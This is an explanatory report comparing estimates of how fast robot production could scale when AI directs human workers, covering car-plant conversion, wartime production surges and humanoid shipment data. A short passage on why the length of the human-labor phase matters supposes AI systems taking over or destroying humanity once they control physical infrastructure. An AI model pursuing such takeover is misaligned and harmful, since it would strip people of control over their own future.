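# Estimates of how AI-guided human labor would speed the ramp-up of robot manufacturing

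## What is the phase in which AI directs people to build robots?

AI-directed human labor is physical work that people do while an AI system plans and coordinates it and instructs each worker, for example through a phone and a headset. Several analysts expect such work to matter a great deal for a limited time. They suppose that AI will master most thinking work before robots can do most physical work. During this interval, called the human-labor phase, AI would need people to build the factories, the power plants and the first large waves of robots. The phase ends when robots do most of the building, including making more robots. Production could then grow at a fast and rising rate, which researchers call an industrial explosion.

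Most of the numbers come from four sources. In a June 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that AI-directed workers and converted car factories could within a year build enough robots to outproduce human physical labor. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, a self-described rough note from the research group Forethought, estimated that AI direction would increase physical output about tenfold. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) calculated how quickly robot output could rise after a surge in demand. In a 2026 series that begins with *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, Damon Binder of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving used US records of what industries buy from each other to calculate how fast a fully automated economy could reproduce itself.

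Only two of the four analyses, Shulman's and Davidson and Hadshar's, include a phase in which AI directs human workers. Denain and Rivière describe the period before that phase and assume ordinary human engineers, managers and factory workers throughout. Binder's calculations start after it, when robots and AIs have already replaced the workers.

All of them except Denain and Rivière assume that AI thinking work is cheap, plentiful and at least as good as that of very capable people. Shulman imagines enough computing power to run tens or hundreds of millions of human-scale minds, each better trained for its task than any person could be. Binder assumes a little less. He has in mind AGI (artificial general intelligence), by which he means a system that can do essentially all the work a person can do remotely. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, a summary for general readers from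 August 2026, he judged that AI had not yet reached that level. He also expects that even if the first such system cost as much as a human worker, it would cost a fraction of that within a year. The estimates of the human-labor phase depend heavily on this assumption of capable, cheap AI, since an AI that coached no better than an average foreman would add little to the guidance most workers already have.

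### Why thinking work may come first

Davidson and Hadshar give three reasons why AI should learn thinking work before physical work. The most important thinking tasks, such as AI research, cover a narrower range than physical tasks. Far more data exists on how people do thinking tasks, in documents, meeting notes and potentially screen recordings, whereas data on physical tasks is expensive to collect. Thinking tasks also take place entirely on computers, which avoids mechanical problems such as slipping, jamming and wear.

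AI models are also easier to copy than robots. Once a developer has trained a model, millions of copies can run at once, but someone who perfected a humanoid robot tomorrow would still need years to manufacture a million of them. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world built only about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Shulman makes a similar point about the order of events. Better software improves every chip already installed, so its gains come first. A better chip design takes months to reach production and doesn't improve existing chips, and gains from robots come later still.

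Davidson and Hadshar also argue that AI technology improves faster than robot technology. This seems to me their weakest reason, because by their own figures computing power per dollar doubles about every two years, AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, and robots double in efficiency every one to four years.

 The ranges overlap, so the case for a lag rests mainly on data and copying.

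People disagree about how long the lag would last. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5*, Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate robots, because people already operate cranes, fly drones and perform surgery remotely. He also analyzed the tasks in the occupations that a self-reproducing industrial economy would need. More than half of these tasks are either unnecessary without human workers or can be done from a desk. Another 6 percent involve operating machines, 8 percent involve looking and measuring, and only 33 percent require movement and manual dexterity.

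The disagreement is about that last third. The roboticist Rodney Brooks holds that today's humanoids will not learn human dexterity, which relies on about 17,000 touch receptors in the hand. Binder replies that people with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and almost no sense of touch, still farm and weld. Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluator METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee had much the same argument in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate in the magazine *Asterisk*. Cotra thinks humanoids are of little use today mostly because their software is poor. Lee also blames the hardware, because a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week is not worth buying, however good its software is. He thinks AI could run a society of people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could do everything those people do at a reasonable cost.

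Even if Binder is right about control, some gap remains, because factories have to produce the robots. In his model of the transition, in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, energy production doubles only after several years. If Lee is right, engineers must first design better robot bodies, and the human-labor phase could be much longer.

### Three stages

Davidson and Hadshar divide the industrial explosion into three stages.

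**AI-directed human labor** comes first because it requires advances only in AI's ability to think. Workers could carry phones with cameras and microphones, and AI could watch what they do and advise each of them in real time. It could also use the data to improve how whole factories run, and coordinate many scattered teams on a complicated project, changing the plan as work proceeds. Shulman's version starts with someone who has no training in the job. In his account, factories pay workers mostly to look and decide, and once AI does that, people become "more valuable for their hands than their heads." Office workers whose jobs AI has taken over could also move to physical work. Binder, too, thinks it plausible that more people would crowd into factories during the boom, since investors would be competing for machinery and construction crews.

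**Fully autonomous robot factories** follow once better direction can no longer make people work more efficiently. A network of factories would make the parts, the machines that make the parts, and so on, until the network as a whole could build another like it. No single robot would need to copy itself. Many of the early robots might be humanoid, because existing equipment suits human bodies, but Davidson and Hadshar expect other designs to be more efficient later.

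Nanotechnology is the most speculative stage, in which tiny machines would build almost any structure that physics allows. The argument for it is that small things can replicate faster than large ones, as bacteria do.

The estimates below cover AI-directed human labor and the handover to autonomous factories. Davidson and Hadshar describe a gradual handover, in which the human share of physical work shrinks as robots improve and people keep the tasks where their advantage is greatest, so it is unlikely to have a clear date. The speed of the AI-directed stage is also hard to predict from the technology alone, because phones and headsets are easy to distribute but regulation and people's reluctance to adapt could slow their use. Davidson and Hadshar add that higher productivity might mean less freedom for workers, and Lee hopes that people would refuse to live under such direction.

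### A single jump and repeated doubling

The estimates combine a one-time gain from AI directing human workers, whose productivity rises until it reaches a limit, with repeated doubling from robots that build robots. The productivity multiplier measures the one-time gain as the factor by which output rises relative to today.

Imagine three scenarios for an economy that builds 100 robots a year. In the first, AI direction raises annual output to 1,000 robots within a year, and output then stays flat. In the second, output doubles every year without that initial jump. In the third, output jumps to 1,000 and then doubles every year.

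| Year | Tenfold jump, then flat | Doubling every year | Tenfold jump, then doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 400 | 2,000 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 1,600 | 8,000 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 102,400 | 512,000 |

By year 4, plain doubling yields more output than the jump alone, and by year 10 it yields a hundred times as much. AI-directed labor still saves time, and it saves the most when robots multiply slowly. A tenfold rise equals about 3.3 doublings, so the jump saves 3.3 years if output doubles yearly and about ten years if each doubling takes three years, less the time it takes to organize. Organizing takes one year in the table, which leaves a lead of 2.3 years when output doubles yearly.

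The doubling time is how long a quantity takes to double, and the growth rate is how fast it grows at any moment, as a share of its current size. Something that grows continuously at a rate *g* per year is e^(*gT*) times as large after *T* years. Setting that equal to 2 gives the conversion:

doubling time = ln 2 / *g* ≈ 0.69 / yearly growth rate

An economy growing at 3 percent a year doubles in about 23 years. Binder's Part 1 uses a continuous growth rate of 0.8 a year as an example, which means doubling in a little over 10 months. Because the growth compounds continuously, the economy ends the year about 2.2 times as large as it began, not 1.8 times. Davidson and Hadshar note that the world's stock of robots last doubled in six years, which is a continuous growth rate of about 0.12 a year.

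"Robot doubling time" means the time in which the stock of robots doubles, but some sources give the doubling time of yearly production instead. The two are the same in steady exponential growth but differ when production levels off. For example, a factory that makes 1,000 robots every year takes one year to bring its total from 1,000 to 2,000, two more to reach 4,000 and another four to reach 8,000. While robots are few, even a very short doubling time does little for the economy as a whole, because people still do nearly all the work.

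A larger starting stock of robots would also shorten the ramp-up. Davidson and Hadshar estimated in 2025 that manufacturers had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots in total. Getting from 100,000 to a billion takes about 13 doublings, or 13 years at one doubling a year. Starting from a million would cut that to about ten years, and people might skip many more of the early doublings by converting whole industries to robot production. Human workers are therefore very important in Shulman's account, although he expects robots to make human hands and legs economically worthless soon afterwards.

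### Why the length of the phase matters

While AI depends on human labor, people can refuse to provide it. Davidson and Hadshar point out that many routes to an AI takeover involve AI controlling new physical infrastructure, so a faster industrial explosion would make a takeover possible sooner. Cotra notes that AI systems that destroyed humanity while they still depended on human labor would destroy their own means of survival. AI direction would make workers more productive and so end AI's dependence on them sooner.

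The balance between countries could shift quickly too. Davidson and Hadshar think that a nation leading in AI and robotics could gain a decisive economic and military advantage if the industrial explosion is fast. Binder calculates that if an economy doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. With a doubling time of four years, the same head start would mean only about 40 percent more production. A large workforce remains an asset until robots are numerous, so the longer the human-labor phase lasts, the more it should favor populous countries over whoever automates first. The leader in AI also need not lead in industry. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a January 2026 podcast, discuss whether authoritarian states could lose the race to AGI and still win the industrial one.

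Something similar holds within countries. Binder argues that governments' need for taxpayers and soldiers has long helped keep them accountable, and that citizens would lose this leverage once machines supplied both the wealth and the military force. New industry would also help advance AI by providing more energy, more computing power, and the equipment for physical experiments that thinking alone cannot replace.

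Cotra suspects that milestones short of complete independence from human labor will be more directly relevant to policy. Examples include how many people a given population of AIs still needs, and whether those people need any expertise or can just follow instructions.

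## How fast can robot production grow under ordinary human management?

In an April 2026 study, Denain and Rivière estimate how fast robot production could grow under ordinary human management, which provides a baseline for judging how much AI direction would speed it up. They assume robots become good enough to do most manual work, so that money and demand no longer limit production. Their estimates mostly leave out robots building robots, which they expect to matter only after the first few waves of capable machines. They project from current growth and past surges in demand, then check the result against the time it takes to build factories and obtain parts.

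### Current production

| Type of robot | Production in 2025 | Time for yearly production to double |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

The doubling times come from production between 2022 and 2025. If humanoid production kept growing at that rate, the world would have about 75 million humanoids by 2031, but Denain and Rivière consider the humanoid trend unreliable. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. Most buyers also want humanoids for research or publicity, because today's models can do little useful work. The market research firm IDC (2026) found that performances, education, data collection and guided tours accounted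 for more than 85 percent of deployments in 2025. The founder of the robot maker UBTech, quoted by the German research institute MERICS, says humanoids in Chinese factories are only half as efficient as people. The market for robot dancers and tour guides is small compared with the market for labor, so this trend is a poor guide to how manufacturers would respond if humanoids could do useful work.

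Denain and Rivière still give the trend some weight. Humanoid makers have invested little in automated production lines because demand has not required it, and investing more could keep growth fast.

They trust the quadruped trend more, because customers buy these robots for inspection, security and surveillance. Chinese manufacturers have undercut the American pioneer Boston Dynamics by more than 90 percent, and a basic model now costs about $1,600. Unitree leads the Chinese manufacturers, with about 40 percent of the market.

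Robotic arms do far more factory work than humanoids, and their production grows slowest. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, published in September 2026, factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11 percent more than the year before. The number in operation rose 9 percent to 5 million. The federation expects 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, a rate at which annual installations would take more than nine years to double. Growth in a mature industry can pick up again, however. Production of arms had long been flat when China's manufacturing expansion set off new growth in the 2010s, and China now accounts for 59 percent of installations.

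### What a surge in demand does to growth

None of these trends includes the sudden demand that capable robots would create, so Denain and Rivière looked for past cases in which a shock forced manufacturers to produce far more of some complicated good. For each case, they compared the yearly multiplier of production before and after the shock (a multiplier of 1.25 means output grew 25 percent a year). The last column shows the acceleration, which is the later multiplier divided by the earlier one.

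| Case | Before | After | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | about 4.7 |
| World production of first-person-view drones, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1.0 | 1.7 | about 1.7 |

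Denain and Rivière take a range of 1.4 to 2.2 from the cases they consider most comparable. It covers planes, tanks and shells but leaves out the two extremes, synthetic rubber and first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera. Synthetic rubber production grew fastest, but it started from almost nothing, and the industry took four years to build even with massive government funding. The figure for drones seems low given their own account of the war, in which production rose from small workshops to more than 2 million a year. The range is less firm than it looks because there are only six cases and it omits two of them.

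Applying the range to robots takes one line of arithmetic. If yearly production now doubles every *D* months and the shock accelerates it by a factor *a*, then

new yearly multiplier = 2^(12/*D*) × *a*

Production of robotic arms doubles every 98 months, so it grows by a factor of about 1.09 a year. A shock would raise that factor to between 1.5 and 2.4, which means production would double every 10 to 20 months. The same calculation gives doubling times of 8 to 16 months for wheeled robots and 8 to 14 months for drones. Denain and Rivière give a rounded range of 10 to 16 months for all the mature types, and 5 to 8 months for quadrupeds.

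The method matters most for industries that hardly grow at present. It multiplies the ratio of each year's output to the previous year's, so an industry with flat output would start growing by 40 to 120 percent a year. If a shock instead multiplied the *percentage* growth rate by 2.2, production of robotic arms would still take almost four years to double. The artillery case supports multiplying the ratio, because shell production was flat before the war in Ukraine and then grew by 70 percent a year, which no multiple of zero growth could produce.

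Denain and Rivière don't know whether these cases overstate or understate how fast robot production could grow. Robots that could replace much of the world's manual labor would be worth far more than anything in the table, so manufacturers could raise more capital and would have stronger reasons to clear bottlenecks. But wartime governments could order whole industries to switch products, which few governments do in peacetime. The growth also lasted only as long as the demand, and war production fell sharply once the fighting stopped.

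### If the surge came at the end of 2027

To turn growth rates into numbers of robots, Denain and Rivière imagine that the shock arrives at the end of 2027. They assume that humanoid growth slows before then to one doubling every nine months, and that the world is making about 200,000 humanoids a year when demand takes off. A nine-month doubling time is a yearly multiplier of 2.52, which the shock would raise to between 3.53 and 5.54. After three years, yearly production would reach

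200,000 × 3.53³ ≈ 8.8 million, or
200,000 × 5.54³ ≈ 34 million

They round this to 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030.

Their final, lower estimate is that 1.5 to 3 million robots a year is clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million is plausible if suppliers expand aggressively and several waves of factories open on schedule. Making more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well, and the robots would probably have to be simple, without very dexterous hands.

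The historical growth rates leave out two delays. Manufacturers need many months to build or convert factories, and suppliers need time to expand production of precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Much of 2028 would therefore go into building capacity, leaving about two years of full-speed growth. Over two years, the same growth rates give about 2.5 to 6 million humanoids a year, close to the range Denain and Rivière defend, so the lost year explains most of the gap between their range and the historical extrapolation.

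The lowest estimated range requires no acceleration. If production kept doubling every nine months after 2027, it would double four times by the end of 2030 and reach 3.2 million a year. Only the higher ranges reflect the demand shock, and even the middle range of 5 to 10 million a year corresponds to a doubling time of six to eight months over the three years. That middle range is probably the fairest baseline for AI-directed labor, because a boom managed by AI would bring the same surge in demand. Comparing such a boom with today's trend would credit AI with growth that higher spending could produce without it.

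Simpler robots could be made in larger numbers. Denain and Rivière's central estimate for quadrupeds, which have a larger existing base and need fewer small reducers, is 8 to 15 million a year at the end of 2030. They think 100 to 200 million drones a year is achievable and 300 to 500 million is ambitious but physically plausible, partly because drone makers can expand before anyone builds special factories.

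Billions of people do physical work, and even at 10 million humanoids a year, manufacturers would need a century to make one billion. Under ordinary management, people would therefore still do nearly all physical work in 2030, even if capable humanoids had existed for three years by then.

### What manufacturers delivered in 2026

Nobody knows exactly how many humanoid robots manufacturers ship. For 2025, the research firm Omdia counted about 13,000, according to TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026), while IDC counted more than 18,000. Denain and Rivière's estimate of 16,000 lies between these counts and matches the figure in Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*.

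The counts for the first half of 2026 are further apart. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists 19,100 from the firm Smart Analytics Global, more than 22,000 from Counterpoint, and over 30,000 from a Chinese industry alliance that counted only Chinese vendors. Chinese manufacturers made more than 97 percent of the first half's shipments, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026).

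It is safer to measure growth from one research firm's counts than from a mixture of several firms' counts. Counterpoint's newest count, reported in DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026), is more than 38,000 humanoids shipped in the first nine months of 2026. More than 16,000 of those shipped in the third quarter, as many as in all of 2025. If the fourth quarter equals the third, the 2026 total will be about 54,000, or 3.4 times the 2025 total, a doubling time of just under seven months.

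That doubling time is a little longer than the earlier six months but shorter than the nine months Denain and Rivière assume for the end of 2027. In the third quarter, production ran at a rate of 64,000 robots a year. To reach 200,000 a year by the end of 2027, it would have to double only about every ten months from that rate, so their scenario's starting point looks reasonable and perhaps a little low.

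Most of these robots still don't do industrial work. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) attributes over 60 percent of the first half's shipments to entertainment, performance, data production and research. Manufacturing took 13 percent and warehousing and logistics 5 percent, or roughly 4,000 robots in six months. Counterpoint had earlier forecast that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry would take 72 percent of installations in 2027, which would require the mix of customers to change very quickly. DIGITIMES reports that shops, theme parks and public venues were the main source of growth in the third quarter.

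The Chinese firm Unitree shipped more than 7,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to Counterpoint, compared with 4,200 in all of 2025, according to Omdia. Its revenue grew much more slowly, by 56 percent over the first nine months of 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Revenue includes other products, such as quadrupeds, but the slower growth is a reminder that a small, cheap humanoid counts the same as a full-size industrial one in shipment figures.

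IDC expects growth to slow, with shipments reaching just over 510,000 in 2030. That would mean shipments doubling about once a year from its 2025 count, without any demand shock.

### What they have announced

Announced capacity is much larger than output. Agility, an American humanoid maker, plans to make 10,000 robots a year at its RoboFab plant, but Denain and Rivière estimate that it currently makes between 150 and 500. In July, China's AgiBot, the largest producer, expected to ship 40,000 to 50,000 robots in 2026, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). By September it had made 20,000 humanoids in total, including the 5,168 that Omdia counted for 2025. If the plan refers to humanoids alone, AgiBot would have to make more of them in the last quarter of 2026 than it had made until then.

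American firms have large plans too, and Tesla's are the largest. Counterpoint Research describes both Figure AI and Tesla as having aggressive plans for production lines that use robots. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, reported that Tesla has started early production of its Optimus humanoid in Fremont, California, where it used to build two car models. Tesla designed the line for a million robots a year and has installed most of it. At full speed, this one line would make five times as many humanoids as Denain and Rivière expect from the whole world at the end of 2027.

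Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said in October 2026 that the company would need at least another year to reach about 20,000 robots a week, because parts of the design were still changing. He expects deliveries to other companies to begin around the end of 2027. Before then, Tesla has to improve the AI, the hands and the robot's durability, and it plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots just to practice tasks and collect training data. Production figures would include those robots long before they replaced any workers.

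Tesla has published no figures for Optimus output, orders or sales (易, 2026, *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*), and its latest quarterly report leaves the entry for Optimus capacity blank. Its long-term goal is still to make 10 million robots a year at a second site in Texas, which is the top of the range that Denain and Rivière consider plausible for the entire world in 2030. Musk expects a slow start. Optimus has about 10,000 parts, and he said that output will depend on the weakest link in their supply.

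## What did the first estimates of AI-directed robot building assume?

Carl Shulman made the earliest of these estimates in a few minutes of his 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He assumes that AI is already far better than people at thinking work and can control robots well, and asks what human bodies could still add. AI would supply plenty of thinking, and wheels can often replace legs. Hands would be the scarcest part, because robot hands are expensive and manufacturers make few of them, partly for lack of software that can use them well. But people have billions of hands that are idle for most of the working day.

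His argument runs through six steps:

| Step | Shulman's starting figures | His result |
|---|---|---|
| Move people from thinking work to manual work | Hand motions are about 10% of work | About 10 times as much manual labor in a rich country |
| Coach workers everywhere to rich-country standards | World average income about $10,000; skilled workers in rich countries earn over $100,000 | 5 to 10 times the productivity |
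| Convert the car industry | Over 60 million cars a year | 1 billion robots a year |
| Expand the converted industry tenfold | Cars are 2 to 3% of the economy | 10 billion robots a year |
| Run the robots day and night | 168 hours a week | Robots outproduce human arms and legs in less than a year |
| Let robots build more robots | Robots at about $50,000 each, with costs falling | Robot numbers double in months |

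### More hands, and more skillful ones

Shulman argues that a rich country could have about ten times as much manual labor as it has now if office workers moved to manual jobs and AI took over the looking and deciding.

If hand motions take up a share *s* of working time, a country can gain at most a factor of 1/*s*. A share of 10 percent allows a tenfold gain, but only if people use their hands for every minute of the working day. If they spent half the day walking, resting or waiting for parts, the gain would be fivefold. The 10 percent is also a guess. Binder found a share of one third for dexterous tasks in the occupations an industrial economy needs, which would limit the gain to threefold.

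The gain in productivity comes from skill. Shulman thinks a typical worker could produce five to ten times as much with AI coaching. He bases this on a comparison of incomes, but a tenfold gap is probably too wide. If the $10,000 income in that comparison is an average over everyone, including children and retired people, the average worker produces roughly twice that, and the gap is closer to fivefold.

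Shulman himself calls this a "naive view" because it ignores the delay in building new tools for the workers. That is a big omission, since builders in rich countries produce more partly because they have cranes, excavators and reliable electricity, which a headset doesn't supply. In the first months, AI could close only the part of the productivity gap that comes from skill and organization.

High incomes in rich countries already include pay for the thinking work that AI would take over. The two gains therefore overlap, so it would also be a mistake to multiply them and expect a hundredfold increase, which Shulman doesn't do.

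### A billion robots a year

These workers would need factories, and Shulman would get them by converting the car industry. Makers of industrial robots sell hundreds of thousands of machines a year for tens of billions of dollars, whereas carmakers take in more than $2 trillion. If carmakers produced the same mass of robots as they now produce of cars, he says, they could make a billion human-sized robots a year. He gives no weights, but at 1,500 kg per car the numbers work out:

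60 million cars × 1,500 kg = 90 billion kg, or 90 kg for each of a billion robots

This does not allow for waste or for the extra difficulty of making robots. An industry ten times as large would make 10 billion robots a year. Shulman describes that industry as about a third of today's economy, though ten times his figure of 2 to 3 percent is 20 to 30 percent.

Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025), did a similar calculation with the weights written out. Todd, a cofounder of the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, starts from 90 million cars a year and assumes that half of the industry's capacity by weight would carry over to robots of 80 kg each:

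90 million × 1,500 kg × 0.5 ÷ 80 kg ≈ 840 million robots a year

He rounds this to a billion and thinks carmakers could reach that number in perhaps less than five years. He expects enough demand for that many because a robot might eventually cost less than a dollar an hour to run and billions of people do physical jobs.

Shulman and Todd get nearly the same answer because their differences cancel. Todd counts 1.5 times as many cars but assumes that half the capacity is lost. Shulman's car count with Todd's 50 percent would give about 560 million, while the higher car count with the higher share of usable capacity would give 1.7 billion. The estimates are also not independent. Todd says in his introduction to the forum discussion of his post, *Once robots can do physical jobs...*, that it contains little new for anyone who has followed Shulman.

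### Less than a year

Shulman expects robots to outproduce human physical labor in less than a year, largely because they can work longer hours. A robot that never stops works 168 hours a week, 4.2 times as long as a person working 40 hours. If three billion people do physical work for 40 hours a week, about 710 million robots working at human speed would match them.

At a billion robots a year, producing 710 million takes eight and a half months. That leaves three and a half months to convert the factories. Denain and Rivière found that American carmakers need six to ten months to refit an assembly plant, which would bring the total to between 15 and 19 months, even if every plant ran at full speed from its first day. Shulman's deadline therefore requires either much faster conversion or output well above a billion robots a year before the year ends. He counts on "expanded facilities" as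 well as converted ones, but doesn't say how long the expansion would take.

Todd's five-year estimate is also a judgment. He points to the Second World War, when American carmakers switched to making planes and tanks within a few years, and to Tesla, which can build a very large factory in about two years. He also calculates that, without converting factories, growing from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years if output doubled every year. At 30 percent annual growth, which many large companies have sustained and which he treats as a lower bound, it would take 44 years.

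Going from 10,000 robots to a billion in five years means multiplying output by ten every year. A commenter in the forum discussion thought wartime aircraft production had grown about that fast at first, and Todd replied that ten times a year for five years "sounds like a lot". The growth rates that Denain and Rivière collected support his doubt. American fighter production grew 2.8-fold a year, and at that rate the increase would take 11 years. Even at synthetic rubber's 4.65-fold growth, it would take seven and a half years. So the five-year figure depends on conversion producing a sudden jump in output, well above any growth in those wartime records.

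None of this includes help from AI. Todd guesses that superintelligent AI could make the expansion 2 to 10 times faster than historical cases, which would cut five years to between six months and two and a half years. Shulman's "less than a year" requires a more than fivefold speed-up. In the forum discussion, the same commenter argued for roughly that factor. He said that SpaceX seems to work about five times as fast as Blue Origin, another rocket company, and that a superintelligent AI should surpass SpaceX by at least as much as SpaceX surpasses its rivals. He imagined AI spending a week planning how to refit existing factories, followed by six months of work to reach a million robots a year. Production would reach a billion a year within about a year of superintelligence. Todd agreed that a fivefold speed-up sounded plausible.

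The comparison is weak evidence for a factor that affects the estimate so much. Developing a rocket involves many decisions, and a better-run company makes them faster. Much of a factory conversion is spent waiting for other companies to deliver machines and parts, and good decisions at the factory do less to shorten that wait.

Davidson and Hadshar cite Todd's post for how long robot production would take to scale up, and they expect the benefits of AI-directed human labor to arrive sooner. That is reasonable for the coaching, since billions of people already own the phones it would use, but it is less clear whether those people would also build robots sooner.

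### Can factories turn a ton of cars into a ton of robots?

Shulman and Todd both convert the weight of cars into a number of robots. This step is weak because weight measures steel and plastic much better than it measures precision work. Todd's formula replaces each car with about nine robots. Denain and Rivière count 20 to 40 precision reducers in a humanoid, so carmakers would need 190 to 375 of these gears for every car they stopped making. The gears weigh little and are already the scarcest component.

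Readers of Todd's post raised the same problem. One suggested that a kilogram of humanoid robot might need twice as much processing as a kilogram of car, and Todd agreed that he should have included this. Another pointed out that people would still want cars. Todd replied that converting half the plants would still yield half a billion robots, and that a factor of two matters little in an estimate this rough. Applying both factors of two, though, would cut his estimate from 840 million robots to 210 million.

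Estimating by floor space gives a different answer from estimating by weight. Car plants make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot a year, according to Denain and Rivière. They estimate that RoboFab, Agility's humanoid factory, would make about 0.09 robots per square foot if it reached 60 percent of its target. At that rate, a converted car plant would make slightly fewer robots than it used to make cars.

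| Method | Robots a year |
|---|---|
| Shulman: 60 million cars, no loss, 90 kg per robot | 1 billion |
| Todd: 90 million cars, 50% conversion, 80 kg per robot | 840 million |
| Todd's method with twice the processing per kilogram | 420 million |
| The same, converting only half the car plants | 210 million |
| All car plants at RoboFab's planned output per square foot | 81 million |

The lowest figure may be too low, because RoboFab is small and new, and a large automated line could fit far more production into the same space. Tesla plans to make a million robots a year in only part of its Fremont plant. At RoboFab's density, that output would take 11 million square feet, or about two of the Texas-scale factories that Denain and Rivière use as their yardstick. But Tesla's figure is only a plan, and the range from 81 million to 840 million reflects how little anyone knows about this step.

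The difference greatly affects Shulman's timetable. At 81 million robots a year, matching three billion workers would take almost nine years unless production kept growing. Converting car plants would still produce far more than the 5 to 10 million humanoids a year that Denain and Rivière consider plausible for 2030, but it could not by itself end the need for human manual labor within a year.

Prices offer another check. Shulman says the value of a car per kilogram is "somewhat less" than that of a high-end robot. By his figures a car sells for about $22 per kilogram. The humanoids in Todd's post cost about $100,000, or $1,250 per kilogram, which is more than 50 times as much. Todd expects the gap to close as production grows, because manufacturers in many industries cut costs by about 20 percent each time output doubles. From 10,000 robots to a billion is 16.6 doublings:

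$100,000 × 0.8^16.6 ≈ $2,500 per robot

A billion robots would then cost about $2.5 trillion a year, close to what the world spends on cars. This supports the weight-based estimate, but only if costs keep falling by 20 percent with each doubling of production, for nearly 17 doublings. Todd notes that estimates of this rate for other industries range from 5 to 40 percent. At 10 percent, each robot would cost about $17,000 and a billion would cost $17 trillion, eight times the car industry's revenue. Shulman would answer that AI removes most of the wage bill. That would lower the cost, although the 20 percent rate may already include part of that saving.

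### The objection about suppliers

A reader who commented on Todd's post thinks both men are looking at the wrong bottleneck. He argues that factories themselves rarely limit production, and that the difficulty is keeping materials flowing into them. Car plants such as Volkswagen's in Wolfsburg are surrounded by companies that supply motors, pumps and seats. Those companies have suppliers of their own, and a storm or a shortage of memory chips can stop the whole chain.

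He also thinks humanoids should be compared to surgical robots and the vacuum chambers in chip factories rather than to cars. Those machines cost about $3 million each, and people still build them largely by hand. Electric cars are mechanically simple, and their makers can tolerate a good deal of error. A robot with 240 separate ways of moving would need long whole-body testing and calibration before it left the factory. He expects the move from laboratory to mass production to take 20 years.

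Humanoids are no longer laboratory pieces, since manufacturers now ship tens of thousands a year. The figure of 240 movements is far higher than useful robots need. Denain and Rivière's typical design has at most 40 reducers, and they note that makers of these gears work to tolerances of micrometers without the clean rooms that chipmakers require. In the forum discussion, another commenter observed that cars and robots share most of their basic components, including batteries, motors, chips and sensors. He added that the first useful robots could stay plugged into the wall, work at half a person's speed on some tasks and wear out after a year.

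His point about suppliers still holds despite these replies. Converting a car plant does not convert the gear maker two steps up the supply chain, and weight-based estimates leave that company out. AI direction could help suppliers more than it helps the assembly line, by teaching thousands of small firms to make unfamiliar parts and by planning deliveries among them. Those firms would still have to buy machine tools, which someone would have to build.

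One of two narrower objections in the same discussion was about lithium. Todd passed on a suggestion that making a billion robots a year would require ten times the world's lithium production, which looks much too high. Denain and Rivière put battery production at 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year, or 2 kilowatt-hours for each of a billion robots. Todd's figure for the power use of Tesla's Optimus is 0.3 kilowatts, so a battery of that size would run it for more than six hours.

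The objection that constant use would wear robots out is harder to dismiss. A commenter wrote that an average American car covers 45,000 miles in three years, but one that ran 20 hours a day would cover about a million and use up two engines and three transmissions. Todd conceded that his estimate of hardware costs could be too low by a factor of two. Frequent repairs would also keep robots from working the 168 hours a week that Shulman's timetable assumes, and people would have to do those repairs in the early months.

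### Tesla's conversion as a test

Tesla is now attempting the kind of conversion that Shulman and Todd describe. Musk announced the Fremont conversion at the start of 2026, and 易 reports that the first robots built to mass-production standards left the line in October. Those nine or ten months fit the usual time for refitting a car plant.

Raising output is taking longer. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) described a report that Tesla was building several hundred robots a week in September, while the robots' hands broke and suppliers could not keep up. Even 500 a week would be 26,000 a year, less than 3 percent of what Tesla designed the line to make. In July, Musk called Optimus "the hardest product to scale manufacturing that we've ever made" (Interesting Engineering, *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check*, 2026). He now expects large-scale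 production around the last quarter of 2027 (EconoTimes, *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says*, 2026).

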